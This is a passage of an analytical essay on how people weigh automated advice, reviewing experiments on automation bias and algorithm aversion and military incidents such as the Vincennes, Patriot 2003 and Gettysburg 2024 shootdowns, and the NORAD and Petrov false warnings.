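| Did not change the answer to match right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

Each percentage in the table is a share of all the trials in its column, whether the advice was right or wrong. Since about half the advice was wrong, the cadets followed roughly 8% of the wrong advice they received and the public 18%, about double the figures in the table. Kahn and colleagues' regression used only the 870 trials with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice score, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it. It gave 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public, so the adjustments made little difference.

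The bottom row probably includes many people who had already given the right answer and so had nothing to change. That may be why both groups seem to have rejected right advice far more often than they followed wrong advice, a pattern Kahn and colleagues call algorithm aversion. The paper describes selecting trials in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but the table has 516 trials with AI advice on the easier aircraft. Random assignment would have given the 236 cadets about 524 such trials in all, whether or not the advice contradicted them.

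The cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly. If they did as well in the test, they would have disagreed with right advice in only about 59 trials, and they accepted it in 29 of those, or half. They would have disagreed with wrong advice in about 199 trials, and they accepted it in 20 of those, or one in ten. By this rough estimate, the cadets were quite good at telling right advice from wrong. They may have been worse at it than the estimate suggests, because the practice aircraft had no time limit.

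Cadets who refused correct advice may not have distrusted the AI. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it. A cadet who has clearly seen the wing tips has a reason to ignore any adviser. The advice was right only about half the time, regardless of how well tested the adviser was said to be, which is no better than chance when the only options are "friend" and "enemy". Most cadets were more reliable than that, though they had no way of knowing this, so refusing the advice was not algorithm aversion in the sense defined above.

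The evidence that the public followed wrong advice more often than the cadets is stronger than the evidence for why they did. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference. But the cadets were also better at the task. The public identified only 52% of the practice aircraft correctly, close to guessing, and someone who is guessing has little reason to resist advice. The regression adjusted for practice scores, but these were based on only five aircraft, so they are a coarse measure of skill. The groups also took part at different times, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had made many people familiar with AI's mistakes.

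The cadets changed 8.5% of their answers when the researchers told them the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6% when they were told it was still in training. Whether the adviser was human made little difference. The public changed answers about equally often in every case. Every test aircraft had a time limit, so the experiment cannot show how either group would have treated the same advice without one.

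### Approving a strike and classifying a contact

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports the largest recent experiments on this question with military personnel. The researchers built a replica of an AI system for recommending targets and tested it on 2,015 Israeli personnel in two experiments. One of the researchers, Yahli Shereshevsky, summarises the results in an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). He writes that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system, especially if many civilians were likely to be harmed. Giving participants more detailed information removed the difference. He reports no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

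An officer deciding whether to approve a strike must judge both whether the software has identified the target correctly and whether attacking it is worth the expected harm. An officer who thinks a wrongful strike is 20 times as bad as letting a real target go should approve a strike only if the identification is more than about 95% likely to be right. If the officer gives a human analyst's identification a 96% chance of being right and the software's 94%, the officer should approve a strike based on the analyst's identification but not one based on the software's. If the two errors were equally bad, the officer should approve both. An officer can therefore be more reluctant to follow software when civilians are at risk without distrusting it any more.

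A refusal also doesn't show that the participant was wrong. It counts as algorithm aversion in the strict sense only if we know that the software was more reliable than the person. According to the abstract, which Schneier quotes in *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanations led to "more thoughtful evaluations" as well as less aversion. An explanation is useful to someone classifying contacts if it makes them accept more right labels than wrong ones, which a higher approval rate alone cannot show. The experiments are good evidence that officers demand more of software than of colleagues before they authorise force, but weak evidence about whether an operator would label a sonar contact correctly, since that operator may be able to report "probably a mine" and leave the decision to act to somebody else.

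*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), published by the Australian Army, describes a test in which officer cadets played a gunner protecting a patrol with a remotely controlled weapon. In each clip of about 20 seconds, someone approached the patrol and produced either a weapon or a harmless object. The cadets were to shoot only if they had positively identified hostile intent, and every decision had a right answer. Some clips carried labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong.

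In the first round, with 54 cadets, the labels did not significantly change how often the cadets decided correctly. The researchers suspected that the clips were so clear that nobody needed labels, so they darkened and blurred the clips for another 27 cadets. The labels again had no significant effect.

In clear clips with wrong labels, the researchers' model puts the chance of a correct decision at 94% when a figure in military clothing held a rifle, but only 32% when the same figure held an oddly shaped camera, one of the harmless objects. Correct labels did not improve these chances, though the cadets could have used help with the camera. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* that the cadets gave the labels little weight because they were confident in what they saw. The cadets usually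 felt confident even when they had decided wrongly, though less often than when they had decided correctly.

Many cadets also reported that they stopped trusting the labels after noticing one mistake. Distrust was the correct response in this experiment, because right and wrong labels were about equally common. But a classifier that is right nine times out of ten will also sometimes make an early mistake, and an operator who then stops trusting it will lose a good deal of help. The experiment does not show how often operators would give up on an accurate classifier in this way.

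The null result is weak evidence about sonar. Several cadets found the clips slow and felt no urgency, and 27 people are too few to rule out a modest effect. When a label was wrong, cadets reported that it harmed their decision in 45% of responses to the blurred clips and 34% of responses to the clear ones. These are the cadets' own impressions, but they suggest that people consult labels more when they cannot see well. A sonar image of a half-buried cylinder is more like the blurred clips than the clear ones.

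### Less time to look

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of photographs for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether both showed the same person. After the photographs disappeared, participants gave a first answer, saw the answer of a simulated face-recognition system and gave a final answer. The researchers told them truthfully that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

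| Viewing time | First answer correct | Final answer correct | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

The system helped participants most when they had the least time, recovering about half of the accuracy they had lost by looking so briefly. They also changed more answers after the shorter views, but this does not prove that they trusted the system more when hurried. Hua and colleagues point out that less accurate first answers differ more often from an accurate system's answers, so participants had more occasions to change their minds.

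When the system was wrong, seeing its answer made participants less accurate. Relative to its initial level, their accuracy fell by 44% with 2 seconds of viewing, 45% with 5 seconds and 31% with 10 seconds. Hurried operators may therefore be worse at catching errors, but the system made only two errors at each viewing time, and the differences between viewing times were not statistically significant. Hua and colleagues had seen the pattern they predicted in a preliminary experiment with easier photographs, but it was not statistically significant either.

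Participants were more willing to change an answer they were unsure of. When the system was right, they switched to its answer in 30% of the trials where they had guessed and 7% of those where they had felt definite. Their definite first answers were correct only 74% of the time, well below the system's 92.3%, so they would have done better to follow the system in every disagreement, even when they felt definite.

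The participants were untrained and could not look again after seeing the system's answer. A sonar operator usually can look again, and rechecking the edge of a shadow may settle a disagreement with the system that someone working from memory could not settle. The experiment also limited viewing time but not answering time, so the task was more like glimpsing a passing object than working through a queue of contacts by a deadline.

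Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, imposed a true deadline by giving 45 novices either 5 or 10 seconds to search each X-ray image of a bag for guns and knives. After a brief glimpse of the whole image, participants searched it through a small window that they moved with a mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each bag they examined. In half the trials, an aid indicated beforehand whether the bag held a weapon. It was right 85% of the time, with eight false alarms and one miss in each block of 60 bags.

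The aid slightly reduced people's accuracy, from 88.3% to 86.3%. The entire drop came from bags without a weapon, where accuracy fell from about 87% to 83%. This would be expected if the aid's frequent false alarms had led people to see weapons that were not there. People also stopped searching these bags sooner when they had the aid.

The participants' own skill explains much of this result. The aid's sensitivity was 2.59, while participants with 10 seconds averaged 2.81, so those who deferred to the aid were often deferring to something less sensitive than they were. Participants with 5 seconds averaged only 1.96 and could have gained from the aid, yet the researchers found no significant benefit for them either. They note that earlier experiments, in which people under time pressure did follow their aids more, used much shorter deadlines. Participants also knew only that the aid could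 make both kinds of error, not how often, so neither group had a good way to tell whether the aid was better or worse than they were.

Time pressure reduced accuracy more for bags that held a weapon (9.4 percentage points lower with 5 seconds than with 10) than for harmless bags (4.0 points lower). The scoring may have exaggerated this difference, because an unanswered bag counted as "no weapon" and a participant who ran out of time therefore missed any weapon in it. The same can happen in real surveillance if a contact that nobody reviews before the deadline is dropped from the list as harmless.

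Hurried people also relied more on where they expected to find something. Rieger and colleagues put 70% of the weapons in one quarter of the image. Participants found weapons equally well everywhere when they had 10 seconds, but with 5 seconds they were 4.8 points more accurate in that quarter than elsewhere. An operator who knows that mines usually lie along the edge of a channel may find those mines faster, but is then more likely to overlook one in the middle.

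### Responding to alarms and trusting silence

Joachim Meyer, who studies warning systems, distinguishes two ways operators use an alarm. *Compliance* is responding when it sounds, and *reliance* is refraining from action when it is silent. *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* (Yamani, 2025) uses the example of a smoke detector. People who leave the building when it goes off are complying, and people who stay at their desks when it is silent are relying on it. Researchers often use "reliance" for any use of a machine's output, but Meyer uses it only for refraining from action when there is no alarm.

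The distinction matters because false alarms and misses spoil different signals. Suppose a drone's collision aid judges 100 situations, half of them dangerous, and is right in 70. It could make all its errors in one direction:

| | 30 false alarms, no misses | 30 misses, no false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| When the alarm sounds | 80 times, 63% of them dangerous | 20 times, all dangerous |
| When the alarm is silent | 20 times, all safe | 80 times, 63% of them safe |

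An operator using the first detection aid has reason to check alarms before responding, but no reason to worry when the aid is silent. With the second aid, the operator has reason to worry about silence but can respond to alarms without checking them first. A quoted reliability of 70% is not enough for the operator to decide whether to check alarms or silences.

Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, tested this with 68 people who monitored simulated drones. Participants complied more with an aid prone to misses and relied more on one prone to false alarms. False alarms are often more noticeable than misses, but the pattern still appeared when the researchers made both equally noticeable. *Automation reliability in unmanned aerial vehicle control* (2006) had already used the same distinction to study people flying a simulated drone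 while doing several other tasks.

Participants' trust ratings fell about equally with both kinds of error. In Yamani's account of the same study, trust helped explain how errors affected compliance but not how they affected reliance. An operator who ignores the classifier's flags and one who checks every unflagged image may therefore report the same level of trust. Supervisors would learn more by counting how often operators do each. The aids in the study were wrong 30% of the time, which Yamani considers unrealistically high, so the effects may be smaller with a better aid.

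Operators can reasonably comply less with an aid that gives many false alarms, but they can also discount it too much. In the harbour example, only 18 of the classifier's 117 flags were on mines, so the first ten flags would contain no mine about one time in six. An operator who sees such a run may conclude that the flags are worthless, even though each remaining flag is still more than 15 times as likely to be on a mine as an object chosen at random.

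A 2023 experiment studied the effect of false alarms in sonar mine detection. Fifty people, mostly students, looked for mines in sonar images and gave a first answer. They then saw advice from recognition software and from a "co-commander" before giving a final answer. Participants believed the co-commander was another volunteer in the next room, but the researchers had programmed the advice. Both advisers were right about 70% of the time. For half the participants, the software gave false alarms on 25% of images and missed mines on about 6%. For the others, the researchers reversed those rates.

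Trust in the software fell equally in both groups during the session. But participants whose software gave few false alarms and missed many mines trusted the co-commander more than the other group did, and became more confident in themselves. They had probably marked objects the software had not marked and concluded that they were better at the job.

During the main task, participants received no feedback on whether a flag was correct. People who cannot tell a false alarm from a hit have little reason to grow tired of false alarms. Sonar operators often lack such feedback too, so a classifier may produce many false alarms without its operators noticing. The "cry wolf" effect seems more likely where operators soon learn whether an alarm was correct, as when a screener opens a bag. The published results cover only participants' self-reported trust, so they do not directly show whether participants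 followed the advice.

The two advisers could also have encouraged participants to keep their first answers. The only choices were "mine" and "no mine", so when the advisers disagreed, one of them always agreed with the participant, making a majority of two to one. A second opinion is therefore less of a check than it appears to be, unless the operator gives more weight to the better adviser.

### Why people miss rare targets

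People miss a much larger share of targets when targets are rare. Experiments often put a target in half the images, but in a real survey targets may be one object in a hundred. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools among other objects in a simulated baggage search. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

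A higher criterion accounts for part of this. Take an operator with a d′ of 2 who looks at 1,000 images, ten of which show a mine. With a neutral criterion, the operator misses one or two mines and raises about 157 false alarms. To make as few mistakes as possible, the operator would have to say "mine" only on overwhelming evidence. The operator would then raise hardly any false alarms and be right on 99% of the images, but would miss nine of the ten mines and so be nearly useless. Most people do not go that far, but they notice the nuisance of each false alarm and may never learn of their misses.

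People also stop looking sooner when targets are rare. A search can end once the target is found, but someone who has found nothing must decide when to give up. In Rieger and colleagues' experiment, correct answers took an average of 2.8 seconds when there was a weapon and 5.3 seconds when there was not, and participants had uncovered only about half of the image area in the searches without a weapon. When nearly every image is empty, people who give up early are nearly always right, so they learn to search for less and less time. They will miss a target they never look at, however lenient their criterion is. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) found evidence for both a stricter criterion and an earlier end to the search.

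A classifier changes how rare targets are among the objects an operator reviews. In the harbour example, mines are 1% of all objects but 15% of the flagged ones and about 0.1% of the rest. An operator who reviews only flagged objects sees targets fairly often and should suffer less from this effect. Checking unflagged objects for misses means searching nearly 1,000 of them for each mine, and the lack of a flag is another reason to hurry. Few people will do that well for long. Analysts who are expected to catch the classifier's misses in spare moments are doing the kind of search that this research suggests people do worst.

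An operator's hit rate in a training exercise with many targets probably overstates the share of targets they will find on a survey. Even if their eyesight and knowledge are the same in both settings, their patience and their criterion for reporting a target may differ.

### How far aided decisions fall short

People with an automated aid usually do better than people without one, but often worse than the aid alone. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, participants' final answers were right 78.9% of the time, compared with 92.3% for the face-recognition system. Participants' own judgements were so much weaker than the system's that even an ideal combination of the two would have scored only about 93%, so the best simple policy was to agree with the system every time.

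Hua and colleagues' participants scored almost exactly what they would have scored on average by tossing a coin whenever they disagreed with the system. That baseline, halfway between their own accuracy and the system's, is 78.8%, which is also within half a percentage point of their result at each of the three viewing times. They were not choosing at random, since they changed their minds more often when unsure, but they did no better than a coin toss because they accepted only about half of the system's right corrections, along with around 40% of its wrong ones.

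In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) asked participants to judge whether orange or blue dots were more numerous in a random pattern, with an aid that was right 93% of the time. The researchers compared each person's sensitivity with what it would have been under seven ways of combining their own judgement with the aid's, including the statistical ideal and the contingent criterion model. Actual sensitivity was closest to that predicted by the two least efficient methods. It made little difference whether the aid gave a plain answer or a graded one, so these participants gained little from the extra information in a graded score.

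The luggage experiment shows a similar gap. Meyer and Kuchar's approximation for an aid that gives yes-or-no answers suggests that an ideal screener could have reached a sensitivity of about 3.0 with 5 seconds and about 3.5 with 10 seconds. Participants averaged 1.96 and 2.81. So even the 10-second group, who performed better than the aid, could have benefited from it if they had given it the right amount of weight. These benchmarks assume that the aid's errors were unrelated to the participants', which is more plausible here than in sonar because the researchers decided which bags the aid would get wrong.

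An aid might also save time. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly people classify a shape as closer to a circle or an ellipse. It reports two experiments, each with 36 students. In some trials, an aid that was right either 82% or 50% of the time suggested an answer beside the shape. The other trials had no aid.

Their measure, the *capacity coefficient*, compares the share of responses that people complete by a given moment with and without the aid:

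C(t) = ln F(t) without the aid ÷ ln F(t) with the aid

Here F(t) is the share of responses complete by time *t*. If half the responses are complete after 600 milliseconds both with and without the aid, C is 1, and the aid has not changed people's speed. If only 40% are complete with the aid, C is ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.4, or about 0.76, and the aid has slowed people down. A value above 1 means the aid has sped them up.

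When the suggestion was right, the coefficient did not differ significantly from 1 overall, so the aid saved no measurable time. When it was wrong, the coefficient fell below 1 for the easy shapes in the first experiment and for all shapes in the second, where the two aids and the unaided trials came in random order. Wrong suggestions therefore often slowed decisions. The more reliable aid did improve accuracy on the difficult shapes in the second experiment. These decisions took less than about a second, and reading the suggestion took up a noticeable part of that. The time needed to read a label is trivial for an operator who spends five minutes on a contact, but even a good aid may slow an air-defence operator who has several tracks and a few seconds.

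People may combine their own judgment with an aid's poorly in part because they underestimate the aid. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Barg-Walkow and Rogers in which the automation was always 75% reliable, but different groups were told it was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable. Only the group told 90% estimated the reliability about right. The other two groups put it too low, even though one had been told the correct figure. People may expect a machine to be perfect and take each error as a sign that something is wrong with it. Quoting inflated figures to correct for this would be risky, because operators who found out would have good reason to doubt later figures.

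Zhang and colleagues cite work by Wickens and Dixon suggesting that an aid less than about 70% to 75% reliable can leave people worse off than no aid at all. But in the luggage experiment, an aid with 85% reliability did not help people whose own accuracy was 88%, so the threshold does not apply generally. How much weight an aid deserves depends on how it compares with the person using it, on the same contacts and in the time available.

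An operator who knows how often the system is right, and how often they are right themselves when they feel sure, can decide before the watch which answer to prefer when there is no time to think. The face-recognition system was right 12 times for each error, while participants who felt definite were right about 3 times for each error. If the errors are independent, and matching and non-matching faces are equally common, the system is about four times as likely as such a participant to be right when they disagree. Someone whose definite answers were right 95% of the time, or 19 times for each error, should keep their own answer. Few operators can make this comparison today, because it requires a record of how often they were right when they felt sure.

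## Incidents in which people corrected or misread their systems

The crews in the incidents below believed that missiles or aircraft were about to kill them or others, whereas people in an experiment know that nobody will die if they accept a wrong label. Inquiries into such incidents are less tidy than experiments, but some draw on recordings that show, second by second, what information the crew had.

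### Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its Aegis system, a long-range radar with computers that track aircraft and direct missiles, recorded on tape the data available to its operators. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team compared the tapes with the crew's recollections in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The times below are GMT.

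| Time | Distance and altitude on the tapes | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 nautical miles, just after take-off | Tagged the aircraft "unknown – assumed enemy" |
| 06:49 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | Began radio warnings |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | Reported a military IFF code and changed the tag to "F-14" |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Proposed to fire at 20 miles; one officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft |
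| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | Held fire and repeated the warnings |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Soon afterwards, began reporting a descent |
| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | Fired two missiles |

As the aircraft climbed, the ship's operators radioed it warnings that gave its altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. About a minute later, the captain was hearing reports that it was descending.

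The belief that the airliner was a fighter began with an IFF reply. Military aircraft use Mode II, while any aircraft can use Mode III. The airliner replied only in Mode III, with the code the Bandar Abbas control tower had given it. But the ship's identification supervisor saw a Mode II reply with a code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. He had selected the airliner's track at take-off and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen moved with the aircraft, but his IFF indicator kept accepting replies from around Bandar Abbas, which was also a military airfield. Fogarty concluded that the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground there, because atmospheric conditions that morning let radio signals travel unusually far.

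A Mode II reply from the aircraft would have been strong evidence that it was not an airliner, since Airbus had never delivered an airliner with that equipment. But the crew attached the reply to the wrong object. After the F-14 report, an operator queried the aircraft again and received only Mode III, which could have exposed the mistake, but the crew kept the F-14 label.

Other context supported both a military and a civilian identification. The ship had received warnings of an attack over the holiday weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, but ten civilian flights were also due to leave the airport that day. The supervisor checked the timetable, but Flight 655 had taken off 27 minutes after its listed time. The next listed departure was more than two hours away, so a late Flight 655 was the obvious civilian explanation.

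Experience may also have misled the crew about what share of the aircraft in the area were commercial. In the previous month, American ships there had challenged 150 aircraft, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were commercial. But ships mostly challenged aircraft that already looked suspicious. More than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf each week, nearly all without being challenged.

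The captain, Will Rogers, had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time on the gunboats. He made his decision only 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent, but that was long enough to check the altitude. His air-defence adviser had the figure on the console in front of him but accepted the spoken reports. The adviser later explained that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he had found reliable.

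Nobody has fully explained the reports of a descent. The operator may have read out distances that others took for altitudes, or confused the two on his display. Navy medical specialists suggested that he unconsciously made the data fit an attack once he was convinced the aircraft was an F-14. Some of the crew remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the aircraft passed through only as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile hit.

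The frigate *Sides* was about 18 miles away, and its radar also showed a climbing aircraft. Two of its crew thought the aircraft was a pilgrim flight. They said they had told their tactical officer, who did not remember hearing it. The frigate's captain judged the aircraft no threat and turned his attention elsewhere. *Vincennes* had taken tactical control of *Sides* minutes earlier, and its crew could have asked for the frigate's assessment.

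### Did Aegis identify an airliner?

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) give a simpler account in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off, but the crew failed to recognise this. They present the case as an example of bias against automation.

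The tapes show that the aircraft was climbing, but Aegis never labelled it civilian. An operator following a standing procedure assigned the first tag, "unknown – assumed enemy", and the radar could not show how large the aircraft was. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the U.S. Department of Defense report that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. The Mode III reply and the steady climb were consistent with an airliner, but a person had to draw that conclusion. Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III at times and sometimes followed civilian air routes.

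The crew therefore put a wrong label on mostly accurate data, partly because an indicator could show one aircraft's reply while the operator was looking at another. This does not fit the definition of algorithm aversion, because the system had produced no identification for them to reject.

Fogarty partly supported the CSET version. He thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the information in the ship's central computer. But Crowe argued that without the F-14 tag, the aircraft would have remained "assumed enemy" and the captain would have treated it the same way. Crowe also doubted that the false report of a descent was decisive, while General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought it might have been. The tapes cannot settle this because they do not record how the captain weighed what he heard.

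### Patriot batteries, 2003

In the Patriot shootdowns, the software itself mislabelled the aircraft. Patriot is an American ground-based system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and can fire at them automatically or once an operator approves. At 2.48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, the Americans had mistaken it for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters.

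The sequence was short:

- The Tornado's IFF stopped working, probably because of a power failure, though it seemed normal to the two men on board.
- The Patriot system classified the approaching aircraft as an anti-radiation missile.
- The battery's operators queried the track and received no reply.
- They had about a minute to decide, believed that the missile was coming at them, and fired.

Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had been following its self-defence rules. He listed the Tornado's IFF failure as one of several contributing factors. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the British inquiry also criticised the system's criteria for classifying targets, the rules of engagement, the firing doctrine and the crew's training.

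The crew had few ways to check the label. Their battery was working on its own, and a press report reproduced in the AI Incident Database says the crew was inexperienced and had no direct link to battalion headquarters, which might have known of friendly aircraft nearby. The British board thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was about to change. But waiting would have been hard, because the crew thought a missile was about to hit them.

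Before the watch began, the crew had reason to ask how likely an Iraqi anti-radiation missile was compared with a returning allied aircraft, and the answer could have helped them. Iraq fired no such missiles in the campaign, according to the same press report, although the crew could not have known that in advance.

On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory reports that 18% of Patriot engagements in the war hit friendly aircraft. That figure matches eleven engagements in which Patriot hit two friendly aircraft and nine Iraqi missiles. MIT Technology Review reports that Patriot shot down eight missiles and possibly a ninth.

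Coalition aircraft flew about 40,000 sorties within range of as many as 62 Patriot batteries. If each sortie had carried a one-in-20,000 risk of a fatal misclassification, two shootdowns would be expected. As in the harbour mine example, real targets were so rare that even a tiny error rate could make a large share of engagements wrong.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot system's performance in 2005. According to SpaceNews, the board thought the system had too much autonomy and its operators should have played a greater role in choosing targets. That view is reasonable, but a greater role would have done little to help the crew that shot down the Tornado. They would still have seen the wrong symbol, received no reply from the aircraft and had the same minute to decide. To do better, they needed information from outside the battery or a rule that allowed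 them to wait.

Kahn and colleagues at CSET compare how the Army ran Patriot with how the Navy ran Aegis. Both systems can identify targets automatically, recommend engagements for a person to approve, or fire unless a person intervenes. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default, and critics described its training as rote drill. The Navy gave several sailors the job of identifying each track and taught them that equipment such as IFF could fail. Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army's approach encouraged automation bias even when the system was in a mode that required human approval. In some of the 2003 incidents, a person approved firing on a misidentified track.

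Training probably mattered. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) quotes an Army briefing which said that Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied". But the comparison with Aegis cannot show how much training mattered, because it is between a few Patriot accidents and a single Aegis accident 15 years earlier, in which the crew had longer to decide and the software had not identified the aircraft. The more recent shootdown by *Gettysburg*, another Aegis cruiser, further complicates the comparison.

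### Gettysburg, 2024

Late on 21 December 2024, GMT, *Gettysburg* fired at two American F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The first crew ejected and survived, and the second missile narrowly missed. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the mistake to too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, and poor cohesion across the group. Press accounts of the investigation supply the sequence. The clock times come from Marine Corps Times:

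- *About 5 p.m.* The carrier's aircraft set out to attack Houthi forces in Yemen.
- *From about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m.* Link 16, the data network that shares the positions of ships and aircraft, was down.
- *Later that night.* The Houthis responded sooner than expected with drones and missiles, and commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to air defence. As the jets came back, a new watch took over in the cruiser's combat information centre. The crew thought that all friendly aircraft had already landed.
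- *11.25 to 11.26 p.m.* The cruiser fired both missiles. Someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us."
- *The next few minutes.* The battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire until almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

The crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook friendly jets, which appeared on the ship's displays as "unknown", for anti-ship cruise missiles. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the people on watch did not know the ship's IFF was faulty. The fault weakened "unknown" as evidence of a missile. Suppose a friendly jet fails to answer a working IFF query 2% of the time, while a missile never answers. If the odds that a contact is a missile start at 1 to 10, the lack of a reply raises them to 50 to 10, a probability of 83%. If the ship's IFF is broken and gets no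 reply from either jets or missiles, the odds remain 1 to 10, or about 9%.

Other sources of information were also weak that night. A helicopter landing on the cruiser had reduced its radar coverage until shortly before the shots, and an airborne early-warning plane had a faulty radar. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that people across the watch team did not understand when the aircraft would return or by what route. The cruiser had worked with the rest of the group on only seven of the previous 45 days.

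Even so, the crew could have discovered the mistake. The Washington Times (2025) reports that "multiple data points" indicated friendly aircraft. According to Marine Corps Times, a legal officer with the strike group noticed friendly tracks where others had reported a cruise missile, though only at 11.25, as the shooting began. The crew believed that all the aircraft had landed, and could have checked by calling the carrier to ask which were still in the air. How long they had to do so is less clear, because the Navy redacted much of the investigation. A subsonic cruise missile covers roughly ten nautical miles a minute, so a crew that believes one is close has little time for a conversation. But the crew could have asked about returning aircraft earlier, at the change of watch.

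The cruiser fired at the second jet about a minute after launching the first missile, so a prompt cease-fire order might have spared the second jet's crew. The cruiser also tracked a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it, according to Task & Purpose.

Accounts disagree about the cause. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, yet it also describes the faulty IFF and radar. The investigation, as The War Zone quotes it, includes the condition of the IFF and Link 16 among the circumstances behind the decision to fire. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million to correct deficiencies in Aegis. The safer conclusion is that equipment faults helped produce the wrong picture, and that the Navy still held the captain responsible for acting on it. Its investigators judged that his decision was wrong given all the information available to him.

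Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* reports that investigators also blamed the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology and for not voicing concerns. This resembles automation bias more than the *Vincennes* case does, but the system had not labelled the jets as missiles. The crew drew that conclusion themselves, trusting that a friendly aircraft would have identified itself.

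### The NORAD false warning, 1979

At about 10.50 a.m. Washington time on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian air-defence command, showed a large Soviet missile attack. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the American bomber and missile forces. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents involving nuclear weapons, describes what followed.

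Officers called an emergency conference to assess the threat. Missile crews received a preliminary warning, and fighters took off. The president's airborne command post also took off, but the president was not aboard. Meanwhile, officers contacted the radar and satellite stations that supplied the warning system with data, and none had detected an attack. After about six minutes, NORAD concluded that the warning was false.

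Test data simulating an attack had entered NORAD's live warning system. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure, which people often attribute to a training tape loaded by mistake. After the incident, NORAD moved such testing to a separate site.

Checking with the sensor stations worked because the fault lay between the sensors and the screens, so the stations' own data was unaffected. Looking at the screens again or calling the Pentagon would have produced the same false picture. The stations would very probably have detected a real attack on that scale, so the fact that they had detected nothing was strong evidence against one.

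The officers also took steps they could reverse. They launched fighters to prepare for an attack, which did not commit anyone to retaliate and so gave them time to finish the check. A captain deciding whether to fire a missile at an approaching aircraft has fewer such options, though the crew of *Vincennes* used one when they repeated their warnings at 20 miles instead of firing.

On 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused another false warning by putting changing numbers of missiles on the displays. Officers again found that the sensors had detected nothing. In a popular version of the earlier incident, someone telephones Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser, at three in the morning to say that thousands of missiles are on their way. That hour fits the 1980 warning better than the earlier alert, which began mid-morning in Washington.

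### Stanislav Petrov, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre south of Moscow. The centre's computers reported that satellites had detected a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Although the system gave the warning its highest reliability grade, Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm.

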